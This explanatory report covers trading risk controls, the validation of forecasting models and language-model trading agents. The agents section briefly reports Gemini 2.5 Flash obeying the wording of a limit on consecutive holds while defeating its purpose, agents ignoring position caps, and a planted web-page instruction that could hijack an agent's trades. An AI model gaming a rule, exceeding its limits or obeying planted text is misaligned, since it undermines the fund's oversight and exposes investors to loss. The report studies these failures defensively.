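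A position limit caps the fund's total holding. The fund wants one million shares, so the software should block any order that could take it past that number. It has to count orders already sent as well as completed purchases, because a fast program can send hundreds of orders before the first confirmation arrives. RTS 6 requires firms to include every order in these calculations as soon as they send it. The American rule requires brokers to reject orders that would break preset credit or capital thresholds, both for each customer and for the broker as a whole. The broker must keep direct and exclusive control of these financial checks, so the fund can't loosen them.

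A loss limit stops trading once losses reach a set amount, but that amount is hard to choose. If the limit on the evenly sliced order were $500,000, ordinary price movements would leave about one healthy order in seven with a larger loss at the end of the five hours, and more would exceed the limit at some point before then. A $2 million limit would almost never stop a healthy order, but it would let a faulty program lose four times as much.

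The last control is a kill switch, which cancels a system's open orders and stops it from sending new ones. RTS 6 requires firms to be able to cancel any or all of their unexecuted orders immediately. It separately requires arrangements for shutting algorithms down. Firms must also know which algorithm and which trader, desk or client each order came from, so they can stop a faulty program without stopping the others. The American rule does not mention a kill switch. IT-Online reports that 42% of the 300 banks in one survey had no defined kill switches for their AI models, but the survey, sponsored by the software companies SAS and Microsoft, mainly concerned credit and risk decisions.

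RTS 6 also requires people to monitor trading, with software that alerts them within five seconds of a problem. In that time, the runaway program can buy 25,000 shares. If the trader then needs thirty seconds to understand the alert and react, the total reaches 175,000 shares, or $8.75 million. Alerts are useful for problems that develop slowly, but fast ones need an automatic limit.

Exchanges add their own protection. The EU rules that Better Regulation reproduces require trading venues to limit how many orders each member can send per second and to be able to cancel a member's orders. A runaway order may have to pass checks at the fund, the broker and the exchange. These checks are not fully independent, though, because an exchange doesn't know that the fund wanted only one million shares.

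Hard limits can also be overridden. Under RTS 6, a firm may submit an order that its controls have blocked, provided the case is exceptional, the risk staff verify it and a designated person authorises it. Firms need this exception because a limit set for calm markets may block a sale that would reduce risk in a crisis.

### How well firms run their controls

The FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) examined ten principal trading firms, which trade with their own money, for compliance with RTS 6. All ten had adequate controls on orders before they reached the market. At many firms, an order that broke a limit could not leave the firm's servers. Firms also introduced new algorithms slowly, with small pilot trades that staff watched closely.

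The weaknesses were mostly in how people managed the controls. Some firms had not clearly recorded who was responsible for the controls, and some compliance staff didn't understand how they worked. Some firms' simulations covered too few market conditions. Firms that used outside algorithms relied on their vendors to run the simulations, and some had a poor technical understanding of how those algorithms had been developed. The regulator disclosed in *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025) that it had asked two firms for attestations, which are formal statements about putting problems right.

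The FCA reviewed only ten firms and started from their self-assessments, though it followed up with data requests and meetings. Trading is also these firms' main business, so a bank or asset manager with a smaller trading operation might do worse. Even so, the review suggests that a firm can have all the required limits without knowing who should adjust them when the market changes.

In 2022, a Citigroup trader's order error set off a flash crash in Nordic markets. ESMA and national regulators later examined how firms ran their pre-trade controls, and Deloitte's *Mind the Gaps* describes this review as a response to the crash. In February 2026, ESMA published non-binding guidance for supervisors on these controls, which also discussed AI (ESMA, 2026). RTS 6 doesn't mention AI, but according to Macfarlanes' *Algorithmic trading and artificial intelligence ESMA supervisory briefing*, ESMA expects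 firms to consider AI's influence on their algorithms in their annual self-assessments.

A position limit works the same way whether a fixed rule or a learned model produced the order. When testing a fixed rule, a firm can read it to see which conditions to simulate, but the firm may not know which conditions will make a learned model behave strangely.

### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight Capital, an American broker, accounted for about 10% of trading in listed US shares. A software fault one morning cost it more than $460 million. The fault was in a router called SMARS, ordinary automated trading software that split customers' orders into smaller ones. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes the failure in detail. Knight settled the case without admitting or denying the findings.

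SMARS contained a function called Power Peg, which Knight stopped using in 2003 but left on its servers. Power Peg had a counter that stopped it from sending more orders once a customer's order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the code and didn't retest Power Peg, which would now keep sending orders after the customer's order was complete.

In late July 2012, Knight began installing new code on its eight SMARS servers to handle a New York Stock Exchange program for retail orders. The new code reused a flag that had once activated Power Peg. A technician missed one server, and nobody checked the work. The flag now started the new code on seven servers but still started Power Peg on the eighth.

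Starting at about 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned SMARS and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and nobody acted on them before the market opened at 9:30.

When the market opened, the eighth server began continuously sending small orders for some of the customers' orders that had come in before the opening. Another part of Knight's system recorded those customers' orders as filled but didn't pass this on to SMARS. Senior staff soon saw large positions building up in an internal account. The account had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could block an order. The monitoring screen didn't show the limits, sent no automatic alerts and fell behind when trading was heavy.

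The technology team tried to find the fault while the system kept trading. In one attempt, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, which activated Power Peg on those servers too. After about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders had led to four million trades in 154 stocks. Across 80 of the stocks, Knight had bought about $3.5 billion more than it had sold, and across the other 74, it had sold about $3.15 billion more than it had bought. In 37 stocks, Knight accounted for more than half of the trading and the price moved by more than 10%.

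A price collar would not have been enough. Knight had one that kept prices within 9.5% of the market, but it didn't apply to opening-auction orders received before the market opened, such as these 212. A size limit on each order would probably have done nothing, since the four million trades averaged only about 99 shares.

A check that compares the orders leaving the router with the customer orders entering it would have stopped the fault at its source. If a customer orders 1,000 shares, the check blocks everything after the first 1,000. It has to run outside the router's code, because that code no longer counted the shares already executed. The SEC found that Knight had no adequate check of this kind.

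A firm-wide capital limit connected to order entry would have acted later but still prevented most of Knight's loss. The final loss was about 7% of the $6.65 billion in unwanted positions. If software had blocked new orders once those positions reached $100 million, the same rate of loss would have cost Knight about $7 million. Knight knew how to build such a control because it already had automatic shutdowns for some strategies in one trading group.

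A kill switch could also have limited the loss, but only if someone had used it quickly. Knight had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system. The SEC noted that a simple second check of the installation could have caught the missed server before trading began.

Knight's experience counts against relying on a human on the loop when trading is this fast. Experienced people were watching and saw the problem, but the trading continued for about another 45 minutes. The market access rule was already in force, and Knight had reviewed its controls and concluded that they complied. The review had not considered what would happen if SMARS itself malfunctioned. Knight later paid a $12 million penalty in what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the rule.

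### What limits let through

Hard limits can block orders that are too large, too expensive or too frequent, but they can't assess whether buying the manufacturer's shares is a good idea. An order based on the forecast that was four points too high passes every check, and so does an order for the wrong manufacturer if its share price is similar.

Execution can also go badly within the limits. Suppose a learned program tends to buy just after the price has jumped and pays an extra 20 cents a share. The price stays below the $50.50 cap, but each million-share order costs an extra $200,000, and a desk with fifty such orders a day loses $10 million a day. The fund has to find this waste by comparing results with a benchmark. Tightening the cap to $50.10 would block some of the bad purchases but also leave the order unfinished whenever the price rose by more than ten cents for ordinary reasons.

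A kill switch cancels orders that have not traded, but the fund still owns the shares it has already bought. If the trader stops the faster schedule after an hour, the fund holds 345,000 shares and has to decide whether to finish the purchase by other means. If the fund was also selling a competitor's shares to offset the risk, stopping both programs may leave it with one side of the trade without the other to offset it.

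Suppose the runaway program has bought three million shares before the trader stops it, leaving the fund with two million too many. Selling the excess involves the same trade-off between price impact and price risk. On the earlier assumptions, selling evenly over five hours costs about $400,000 in temporary price impact, with a standard deviation of $960,000. Selling over one hour costs about $2 million, with a standard deviation of $430,000. The fund will probably lose more than either amount, because its own buying pushed the price up and the price may fall back as it sells.

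Software could start selling as soon as the kill switch trips, but selling into a falling market can push prices down further, as automated selling did in May 2010. RTS 6 requires firms to be able to shut down an algorithm without creating disorderly trading, to have arrangements for managing the remaining orders and positions, and to test their plans every year. Someone still has to decide how quickly to sell. When Knight's router stopped, the firm had to decide what to do with unwanted positions in 154 stocks.

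## How a firm can tell whether a forecasting model works

Whether the fund should own the manufacturer's shares at all depends on the forecast. A fund that wants to act on a model's forecasts without reviewing each one needs evidence that they are good on average. This evidence takes years to collect, and a fund can easily produce misleading evidence by accident.

### From data to holdings

The researcher who builds the model starts with a large table in which each row covers one share in one month. The row holds figures an investor could have known at the time, such as the company's size and latest earnings, and the share's return over the following month. If a company corrected its 2015 accounts in 2017, the 2015 rows must keep the original figures. The table also needs to include companies that later went bankrupt, or the model will be trained only on companies that survived.

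She then splits the table by date. With 25 years of data, she might use the first 15 to fit the model, adjusting its parameters until the average squared gap between forecast and actual return is as small as possible. A complicated enough model can fit those 15 years almost perfectly by memorising noise, so she uses the next five years to choose how complicated the model should be. She tests the model on the last five. If she dislikes the result, changes the model and tests it again on the same years, those years become part of the fitting and no longer show how the model handles data it hasn't seen.

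Even a good model forecasts individual shares badly. If the correlation between forecast and outcome is 0.05, the model correctly predicts whether a share will do better or worse than average about 51.6% of the time. A fund profits by spreading its money over hundreds of such forecasts. The simplest method is to buy the 10% of shares with the highest forecasts and sell short the 10% with the lowest, which means borrowing those shares and selling them in the hope of buying them back for less.

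An optimiser also uses the size of each forecast. For a share that moves independently of the rest of the fund, the standard rule gives it a weight of

w = μ / (γσ²)

Here μ is the forecast return above the return on cash, σ is the share's volatility and γ is the fund's aversion to risk. Suppose cash pays 4% and the forecast for the manufacturer is 10%. Then μ is 6%, and the rule produces the $50 million position. With the sound forecast of 6%, μ would have been 2% and the position only about $17 million, so the four-point error triples the holding. The optimiser also puts the most money into the shares with the highest forecasts, and those forecasts are more likely than the others to be too high. Many funds therefore cap each position and shrink the forecasts toward the average.

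### How many years skill takes to show

Investors usually judge a strategy by its Sharpe ratio, which is its average return above the risk-free rate divided by the standard deviation of that excess return. If a fund returns an average of 9% a year, cash pays 4%, and the excess return has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, the ratio is 0.5.

With T years of data, the standard error of an annual Sharpe ratio is roughly 1/√T. A ratio of S is therefore statistically distinguishable from zero at the usual 95% level after (1.96/S)² years. A strategy with a true ratio of 0.5 needs about 15 years, and one with a true ratio of 1 needs about four. Daily data helps the fund measure volatility but doesn't reduce the time needed, because the average return depends only on the portfolio's starting and ending values.

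These waits are optimistic, because a strategy that performs exactly as expected only just reaches the threshold, and half the time it will do worse. To have an 80% chance of passing, the fund needs about 31 years of results if its Sharpe ratio is 0.5, and about eight if it is 1. Forecasting more shares at once doesn't change these numbers, because the Sharpe ratio already includes any gain from diversification.

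### The best of many backtests

Most funds run a backtest rather than wait 15 years before using a model. A backtest simulates how a strategy would have done on past data. But researchers usually run many backtests and keep the best result, which makes a lucky strategy look like a good one.

Suppose a researcher tests 100 independent strategies over five years, and all are worthless, with a true Sharpe ratio of zero. Each measured ratio has a standard error of 1/√5, or about 0.45. The largest of 100 draws from a normal distribution is on average about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, so the best strategy has an expected ratio of 2.5 × 0.45, or about 1.1. Judged on its own, that ratio would pass the 95% test. The table gives the expected best ratio for other numbers of trials.

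| Worthless strategies tested | Best ratio expected in 5 years | Best ratio expected in 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| 100 | 1.1 | 0.6 |
| 1,000 | 1.4 | 0.7 |
| 1,000,000 | 2.2 | 1.1 |

The last row is realistic. Bailey and López de Prado point out that analysts with modern computers can backtest "millions (if not billions)" of strategies. Many of these will be near copies, so the number of independent trials is smaller, but it can still be large.

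Bailey and López de Prado (2014), in *The Deflated Sharpe Ratio*, proposed a correction. Instead of asking whether a strategy's true ratio is above zero, the fund asks whether it is above the best ratio that luck alone would be expected to produce from the same number of trials:

DSR = Φ[(S − S₀)√(n − 1) / √(1 − g₃S + (g₄ − 1)S²/4)]

S is the strategy's Sharpe ratio per period, n is the number of periods, and S₀ is the ratio expected from the best of the worthless trials. Φ turns the result into a number between 0 and 1. g₃ is the skewness of the returns, which measures how lopsided they are, and g₄ is their kurtosis, which measures how often extreme values occur. Strategies that earn small steady gains and occasionally lose a lot have negative skewness, which lowers their score.

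Suppose a strategy has an annual ratio of 1.5 in a five-year backtest with monthly returns. If the researcher tested nothing else and returns are normal, the formula gives more than 99.9%. If the strategy was the best of 100 independent trials, S₀ is about 1.1 a year and the result drops to 78%. If the returns also have a skewness of −1 and a kurtosis of 6, the result drops to about 74%. A fund that requires 95% would reject the strategy in both of the last two cases.

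The deflated ratio of 78% means that a single strategy with a true ratio of about 1.1 would measure below 1.5 about 78% of the time. The chance that a strategy that measures 1.5 has skill also depends on how many good strategies there were to find, so the teaching chapter *Backtesting and Validation* goes a bit too far in describing the deflated ratio as a selection-adjusted probability of genuine skill.

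Harvey (2013) proposes a "haircut" that reduces the reported ratio. One way to calculate it is to multiply the strategy's p-value, the chance that luck alone would produce a result at least as extreme, by the number of tests. A ratio of 1.5 over five years has a p-value of about 0.0008. With 100 tests, the adjusted p-value is about 0.08, which corresponds to a ratio of about 0.8, so the haircut is almost half.

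The teaching chapter also covers a check that estimates the probability of backtest overfitting. The researcher divides the historical data into blocks, for example ten. For each of the 252 ways to choose five of them, she finds the strategy that performed best in those five and checks how it ranks in the other five. If the winner often ranks in the bottom half, her selection method is mostly picking strategies that were lucky. The chapter suggests rejecting the result if the winner ranks in the bottom half in more than 5% of the splits.

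The first two corrections need a complete count of the trials. Researchers forget variants they abandoned after an hour, and a supplier selling a model has little reason to mention its failures. Even the third correction can only compare strategies the researcher kept. A fund can solve part of this problem by using software to record every backtest, but it can't count the trials other people ran before publishing the idea the fund is testing.

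### Changing markets, trading costs and memory

A long history contains more evidence, but the older part may describe a market that no longer exists. Suppose a strategy had a Sharpe ratio of 1 for ten years and zero for the last five, because competitors copied it. Its average over the 15 years is 0.67, which is 2.6 standard errors above zero, so the backtest is statistically convincing even though the strategy no longer works. Using only the last five years would avoid this mistake, but then the standard error is 0.45 and the fund can hardly tell a good strategy from a bad one.

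Trading costs reduce returns most for models whose forecasts change often. If a model replaces half the portfolio every month, the fund sells half and buys half, so it trades the portfolio's full value each month. At a cost of 20 basis points of the value traded, the fund loses 2.4% a year. For a strategy that earns 5% above cash before costs with a volatility of 10%, this lowers the ratio of return to volatility from 0.5 to 0.26. The fund then needs about 57 years of results to show that the strategy makes money.

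A newer problem with language models is that their training text may include the outcomes they are asked to predict. For example, a researcher might give a model the news from March 2022 and ask which shares will rise, when the model's training text runs to 2025. The backtest then partly measures memory, which is useless for forecasting next month. Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025) found in *The Memorization Problem* that language models could recall exact past values of economic and market figures, and that instructing them to ignore information from later dates did not reliably work.

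Hiding company names and dates helps less than it seems to, because the model may recognise a company from its products or lawsuits. A model trained only on text from before the test period would avoid the problem but would usually be weaker than the one the fund wants to use.

The safest test uses only data from after the model's training text ends, which is usually very little data. If the text ends in January 2026 and the fund tests the model in November, it has about ten months. Over that period the standard error of the Sharpe ratio is 1.1, so only a ratio above about 2.1 could be distinguished from zero. When the supplier releases a new version, the test period starts again. The problem is worse in trading contests between language models that last only weeks.

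Mercer advises investors to ask whether a manager controls for overfitting and for look-ahead bias, which comes from testing a model with information that nobody had at the time of the forecast. If the forecast comes from a language model, investors also need to know when its training text ends.

### What studies of past data found

*Empirical Asset Pricing via Machine Learning* (Gu, Kelly and Xiu, 2020) set the pattern for much of the later research. It used data on nearly 30,000 American shares from 1957 to 2016, with 94 characteristics for each share, and tested about a dozen methods on the last 30 years. The best neural networks explained only about 0.4% of the variation in monthly returns. But a portfolio that bought the tenth of shares with the highest forecast returns and sold short the tenth with the lowest, weighted by company size, had a Sharpe ratio of up to 1.35 before trading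 costs.

Over 30 years the standard error is 0.18, so choosing the best of a dozen methods can't explain a ratio of 1.35. The choice of characteristics is harder to rule out as an explanation. Other researchers had already published most of them because they seemed to predict returns, often in the same years that Gu, Kelly and Xiu later used to test their models.

Avramov, Cheng and Metzker (2023) found in *Machine Learning vs. Economic Restrictions* that much of this profit came from shares that are hard to trade. Profits fell considerably when they excluded very small companies or companies in financial distress, and fell further after trading costs. The signals remained profitable in recent years, so the forecasts weren't just an accident of old data. But a $2 billion fund that takes $50 million positions can't make much use of a forecast about a company worth $100 million.

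In a later experiment, Ed deHaan, Suzie Noh and Chanseok Lee of Stanford and Miao Liu of Boston College built an "AI analyst" that took portfolios American mutual fund managers had held and adjusted them each quarter using only public information. According to the Stanford Graduate School of Business, the managers earned an average of $2.8 million a quarter above their benchmarks between 1990 and 2020. The AI analyst added $17.1 million a quarter, about six times as much.

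The AI analyst was a random forest, a model that averages the forecasts of many decision trees, each trained on a different sample of the data. CXO Advisory's *"Hire" an AI Analyst?* (2025) reports that DeHaan and his colleagues gave it 170 inputs and retrained it every year on all the data to date, so it never learned from returns that came after its decisions. They found the result hard to believe and spent a year searching the data and the model for mistakes, without finding any.

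That search makes a coding error less likely but can't remove hindsight, because the researchers chose the method and the inputs decades after the first simulated trades. Random forests date from 2001, so no manager could have run this model in 1990. Even if someone had thought of it, the computing power would have been expensive. Researchers today also know at least roughly which kinds of data turned out to be useful.

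Competition adds another uncertainty. One fund might have earned the extra $17.1 million if nobody else had the model, but if thousands of funds had made the same trades, prices would have moved until most of the profit disappeared. DeHaan and his colleagues treat the gain mainly as a measure of how costly it was for managers to process public information. Their evidence supports that interpretation better than it supports a forecast of future returns. The experiment gives the hypothetical fund good reason to test such a model, but it is a poor basis for estimating what the model will earn from 2027.

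*From Man vs. Machine to Man + Machine* (Cao, Jiang, Wang and Yang, 2024) compared share price forecasts from stock analysts, a machine, and the two combined. The machine was trained on company disclosures, industry trends and economic data. It was more accurate than the analysts in roughly 54% of cases, where equal skill would have given 50%.

The analysts did better when a forecast required knowledge of how an industry or institution works, for example when a company had many intangible assets or was in financial distress. The machine did better when there was a lot of public information. Combining the two beat the machine alone and produced far fewer extreme errors. Avoiding extreme errors matters more to a fund than average accuracy, because a few terrible forecasts can ruin a concentrated portfolio.

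Cao and his colleagues combined the forecasts statistically. They gave the analysts' forecasts to the machine as additional inputs, so it could learn from past data when to give them weight. This is different from a manager changing the machine's forecast when she disagrees with it, and the study doesn't show that her changes would help. It does suggest that the fund should record its analysts' forecasts before they see the model's, because otherwise it can't find out what the analysts add.

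### Funds that run on AI

Live returns avoid several problems of backtests. Nobody can choose a model with knowledge of returns that haven't happened yet, and the fund pays its real trading costs. But live records are short.

The best-known example is the machine-learning fund run by Bridgewater, an American hedge fund firm that manages about $102 billion. The fund had $2 billion when Fortune (2024) reported on it in July 2024. Bridgewater had hired the statistician Jasjeet Sekhon as chief scientist for the project in 2018 and set up a division for it in early 2023. According to Reuters' *Bridgewater's flagship macro fund posts double-digit gains this year, sources say*, the fund now manages over $4.5 billion, gained 16.4% in 2026 up to 29 September, and has returned 13.2% a year since its launch in late 2023.

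Three months earlier, CNA's *Bridgewater's flagship macro fund gains 8.1% in first half amid market volatility* (2026) gave the annual return since launch as 11.3%. The fund gained about 7.7% between the two dates, so one good quarter added almost two points to its annual record. Both reports took their figures from unnamed people, but the figures are consistent with each other and with a launch in December 2023.

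Neither report gives the fund's volatility. If it is 12% a year and cash has returned about 4%, the Sharpe ratio is roughly 0.8. After 2.8 years the standard error is 0.6, so the 95% interval runs from about −0.4 to 1.9, and the fund could be excellent or have no skill. If its true ratio is 0.8, investors will need about six years of results to distinguish it from zero at the usual 5% significance level.

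Comparing the AI fund with other funds doesn't establish whether its model works. In the first nine months of 2026, the AI fund beat the S&P 500, which gained 11.5%, and the average hedge fund, which gained about 7%. Bridgewater's flagship fund, Pure Alpha, gained 18.4% in the same period, after making 34% in 2025. But the AI fund is a macro fund, one that bets on broad economic trends, so an index of American shares is a poor benchmark for it. The AI fund and Pure Alpha also belong to the same firm and may share data, research and some bets.

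The fund's returns can't be credited to the AI alone either. Reuters says the fund uses AI to make investment decisions, whereas the report that 凤凰网 summarised lists Bridgewater among the firms that don't let AI decide trades by itself. Both can be right if people review or limit what the system proposes. Bridgewater says it uses AI tools, which it defines to include machine learning and language models, in connection with managing the strategy. Reuters puts the team at 80 people, and Sekhon now works at Google DeepMind. An investor who buys into the fund today gets the current software and team, which may differ a lot from those that earned the first year's return.

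Exchange-traded funds, which anyone can buy on a stock exchange, have longer public records. AIEQ, the first well-known AI-run exchange-traded fund in the United States, opened in October 2017 and used IBM's Watson software to help pick American shares. It trailed the S&P 500 from then to the end of 2024. This is evidence against the early claims for such funds, but weaker evidence about AI in general. If a fund's return typically differs from the index by 8 percentage points a year, the standard error of its average annual lag after seven years is about 3 points, so even a lag of 5 points a year would be within two standard errors of zero. The software of 2017 was also much weaker than current models.

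The average return of AI-run funds can overstate how well they predict markets, because managers close funds that do badly. Suppose ten funds with no skill open, and the five with the worst returns close within three years. The remaining five will have above-average records for those years by luck, and anyone who looks up today's AI funds will find only those five.

### Independent validation

A person who has spent two years building a model is badly placed to judge it. Banks therefore use independent validation, in which qualified people who did not build the model look for where it fails. British and American supervisors have published guidance on how to do this.

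In Britain, the main document is *SS1/23* (2023), from the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks. The document sets out five principles, which took effect on 17 May 2024 and cover identifying models, governance, development and use, independent validation, and ways to reduce model risk. They apply to banks, building societies and the largest investment firms if the PRA allows them to calculate their capital requirements with their own models. They do not apply to ordinary asset managers or hedge funds.

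Under the Prudential Regulation Authority's *Model risk management principles for banks*, a bank should list all its models and rate each by how much depends on it and how complex it is, so that the riskiest get the most scrutiny. The list should include each model's "operating boundaries", the range of data in which the bank expects it to work. If a bank trained its model on years in which shares never fell by more than 20%, it should assume that the forecasts are riskier to use in a larger fall.

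Validators need enough expertise to challenge the developers and enough standing to report bad news. If a model comes from a supplier, the bank must also make sure it has passed validation to the bank's own standards, and monitor its results on the bank's own data. A supplier's assurance can't replace either step, though many British firms rely on such assurances for important AI systems. KPMG (2023) adds that whoever approves a model should make sure the bank acts on the validators' recommendations.

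In April 2026, the Prudential Regulation Authority's *LIAF01/26* (2026) gave banks receiving their first permission to use such capital models 12 months to meet these expectations, without changing the expectations themselves. Several participants in the Bank of England's roundtables had called SS1/23 a pragmatic basis for adopting AI.

On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other US bank regulators replaced the 2011 guidance with the *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It divides validation into three parts, which a validator could apply to the fund's forecasting model as follows.

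To assess conceptual soundness, she examines how the developers chose the data, assumptions and method. She might check that each row of the table contains only information available at the time, ask how many variants they tried, and compare the model with a simple regression on three inputs. If the regression does almost as well, the complicated model adds risk for little benefit.

Outcomes analysis compares forecasts with what happened. The validator might rerun the backtest with higher trading costs, without the smallest companies, and on years the developers never used. She also has to set a threshold for acceptable performance, which is difficult because even a sound strategy can lose money for several years.

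Monitoring continues after the model goes into use. If the Sharpe ratio drops from 1 to zero, the fund needs about four years of returns to be reasonably sure of the change. The validator can instead measure each month's correlation between the forecasts and the returns across 1,000 shares, but this can take almost as long because shares move together. If the correlation is normally 0.03 and its monthly standard deviation is 0.10, it takes nearly four years to distinguish from zero, compared with about four months if the shares moved independently. Changes in the inputs, turnover and trading costs are visible much sooner, so they make better early warnings, though they can't show that the forecasts still work.

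The American guidance also calls for "effective challenge" by people with the expertise, independence and influence to get a model changed. Small firms may struggle to find such people. In Mercer's 2026 survey, 57% of asset managers had one to five full-time staff working on AI in the investment team. If all of them helped build the model, the firm has to find someone else to validate it.

The American guidance does not bind banks as a rule would. The Federal Reserve states that supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, although they can still act against unsafe practices or breaches of law. Banks normally validate a model before using it, but a bank with an urgent need may use one before validation if it adds limits or monitors the model more closely. The guidance excludes generative and agentic AI, so it does not appear to cover a language model that forecasts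 returns for an American bank. The British principles apply regardless of technology and appear to cover the same model at a large British bank.

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises America's national banks, partly filled the gap on 4 November 2026 with a framework for its examiners. The framework (OCC, 2026) includes market activities among the uses examiners should consider, and has sections on testing, performance monitoring and extensions to model risk management. Banks can learn from it what an examiner may ask. The National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework* (2026) explains that it creates no new requirements for them.

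### How much a record can justify

Even a careful statistical test is unreliable when few of the models tested are good. Suppose five of every 100 models that a fund tests have a true Sharpe ratio of 1 and the other 95 are worthless. In a five-year test at the usual significance level, about three of the good models and two or three of the worthless ones pass, so a model that passes is only slightly more likely to be good than worthless. If only one model in 100 is good, a model that passes has about a one-in-five chance of being good. The fund can improve these odds by testing only models it has a reason to expect to work.

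A short record can disprove a bold claim much more easily than it can prove a modest one. If a supplier advertises a ratio of 3 and the model achieves 0.5 over three years of live trading, the shortfall is more than four standard errors, so the fund can reject the claim. But the fund can't tell from those three years whether the true ratio is 0.5 or zero.

A fund can start using a model before it is certain the model works, provided it can afford the losses if the model fails. For example, a $2 billion fund could give a validated model $40 million, or 2% of its assets. If the annual volatility is 10%, a return one standard deviation below average would leave the fund $4 million short of what it expected, or 0.2% of its assets. The fund would get live results, which no backtest can provide, as long as it froze the model or recorded every change.

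Those results alone don't justify giving the model $400 million. Under the square-root law of price impact, orders ten times as large move prices about three times as far, so a strategy that was profitable at the smaller size may lose money at the larger one. The fund has to increase the amount in steps and measure its trading costs at each step.

A good record also cannot justify removing the hard limits. A strategy that suffers a ruinous loss once every ten years on average has about a 60% chance of going five years without one. If it does, its Sharpe ratio for those years will be misleadingly high.

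## Language-model agents that place trades

An AI agent can handle a whole share purchase, from reading the news to placing the order, whereas a forecasting model only produces a number for the optimiser, the trader and the execution algorithm to act on.

Wang (2026), in *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, describes the basic design. A program prompts a language model with prices, indicators and news, then sends the model's orders to a broker or a simulator. Some agents also have memory or tools, and some divide the work among several models that act as analyst, trader and risk manager.

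### One cycle of an agent

Nof1's *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders* reproduces a complete trade from Alpha Arena, a contest in which the startup gave six language models real money to trade contracts that track cryptocurrency prices. On 19 October 2025, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an account worth $10,259. After receiving the latest prices and indicators, it returned an order for 0.62 bitcoin at 20 times leverage, meaning the account put up only a twentieth of the position's value. The position was worth about $67,000, six and a half times the account.

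The order came with a short justification, a confidence score of 0.72 and a plan to sell at $106,361 or $111,000, whichever the price reached first. Over the next 15 hours and 44 minutes, Nof1's program queried Claude about the position 443 times, and Claude chose to hold each time. The price then reached $111,000 and the software automatically closed the trade, for a profit of about $1,840 before fees. Selling at $106,361 would have lost about $1,030, a tenth of the account.

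If the hypothetical fund used an agent to buy the manufacturer's shares, the cycle would begin with collecting prices and documents. The agent may receive a stale price or misread a correct one. When Nof1 listed prices from newest to oldest, several models read them in the opposite order despite notes explaining the order. Read that way, a share that had fallen from $52 to $50 would seem to have risen. Documents can also contain planted instructions, such as a sentence on a web page telling any AI system that reads it to recommend the manufacturer's shares. The model receives that sentence and the fund's own instructions as text in one prompt, and may follow the planted sentence instead of the fund's instructions.

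Next, the model reasons in text about what to do. It may get a fact wrong, such as writing that the manufacturer has no loans due before 2030 when the accounts list one due next year. It may also get the arithmetic wrong. In one of Nof1's examples, a small Qwen model from Alibaba entered a trade at 4,463.7 and set a target of 4,477.47, which it labelled a 0.5% gain, although a gain of that size would have required a target of about 4,486. The model later noted the inconsistency and held the position instead of taking the profit.

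The agent then calls tools, such as a program that looks up the fund's cash or one that prepares an order. A typical error is using the wrong unit. If the order tool expects a number of shares and the agent enters a number of dollars, an intended $50,000 purchase becomes an order for 50,000 shares, worth $2.5 million. Unclear labels also cause trouble. Some of Nof1's models behaved inconsistently when the prompt used "free collateral" and "available cash" for the same thing, and the problem disappeared once Nof1 defined the terms.

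An agent may ignore a constraint when it proposes an order. The fund's instructions might cap the position at 2.5% of assets, but the agent may ignore the cap once the prompt also contains many pages of news and tool results. An agent can also obey the wording of a rule while defeating its purpose. In one trial, Nof1 temporarily allowed no more than three "hold" decisions in a row. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash issued a command that changed its trading plan, which did not count as holding, and then went back to holding.

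A gateway, the software between the agent and the broker, checks the proposal against the fund's hard limits. Wang's simulator skips orders for shares that don't exist and caps each order at 1% of the share's average daily volume. If the program can't read the model's reply, the portfolio stays unchanged. But the gateway passes any well-formed order within the limits, including one based on the invented loan date.

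The broker fills the order at whatever price is available when the order arrives. Claude's prompt showed bitcoin at $107,982.50, but the purchase went through at $108,026, which added $27 to the total cost of the position. An agent can also mistake a partial fill for a complete one and start the next cycle with an incorrect record of its holdings.

Finally, the result enters the agent's memory. In Alpha Arena, each model was shown its current positions and exit plans but not its earlier decisions, and OpenAI's GPT-5 later had trouble applying a phrase from its own plan. But a longer memory can preserve mistakes. If the agent wrongly writes in March that the manufacturer has no loans due before 2030, it may treat this as fact in June. *Governed Self-Evolution for Autonomous Investing* (2026) describes STEWARD, an agent that stores the full response to every model call and, for most of its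 time in operation, the full input. This lets people re-run a decision and find where it went wrong.

Small error rates at each step add up over a cycle. If each of these seven steps goes right 99% of the time, independently of the others, about 7% of cycles contain an error. An agent that runs once a week would have three or four faulty cycles a year. One that ran as often as Claude did during the bitcoin trade would have about 30 faulty cycles in 16 hours, though many would do no harm because the right action was to hold anyway.

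### How agents did with live prices

Backtests are a poor way to evaluate agents, partly because a language model may have learned the outcomes in training. Wang asked OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna how individual shares had moved over 20-day windows in 2022, without giving it any data. Its answers had a rank correlation of 0.69 with the actual movements. For dates after its training text ended, the correlation was 0.25, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

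Live tests avoid this problem. Protos' *LLM crypto trading contest finds LLMs can’t trade crypto* and Jiemian's *Alibaba's Qwen wins global AI investing contest as U.S. rivals post losses* report the results of Alpha Arena's first season. ThinkAdvisor (2026) carried a Bloomberg article about a later season, in which models traded American technology shares. That season began on 20 November 2025, according to a student project, *Emergent Behavior in Constrained and Unconstrained Financial Environments*. In HKU Business School's *Testing AI in the Real World* (2026), ten models traded mainly currencies. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026) studies two platforms on which customers set up their own agents. On DX Terminal Pro, the agents used customers' real money to trade memecoins, cryptocurrencies that start as jokes or fads. DXAP offers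 leveraged contracts like those in Alpha Arena.

| Test | Agents and capital | Period | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha Arena, first season (Protos) | 6 models, $10,000 each | 17 days from 18 October 2025 | Qwen gained 22% and DeepSeek 5%; the other four lost between 31% and 63% |
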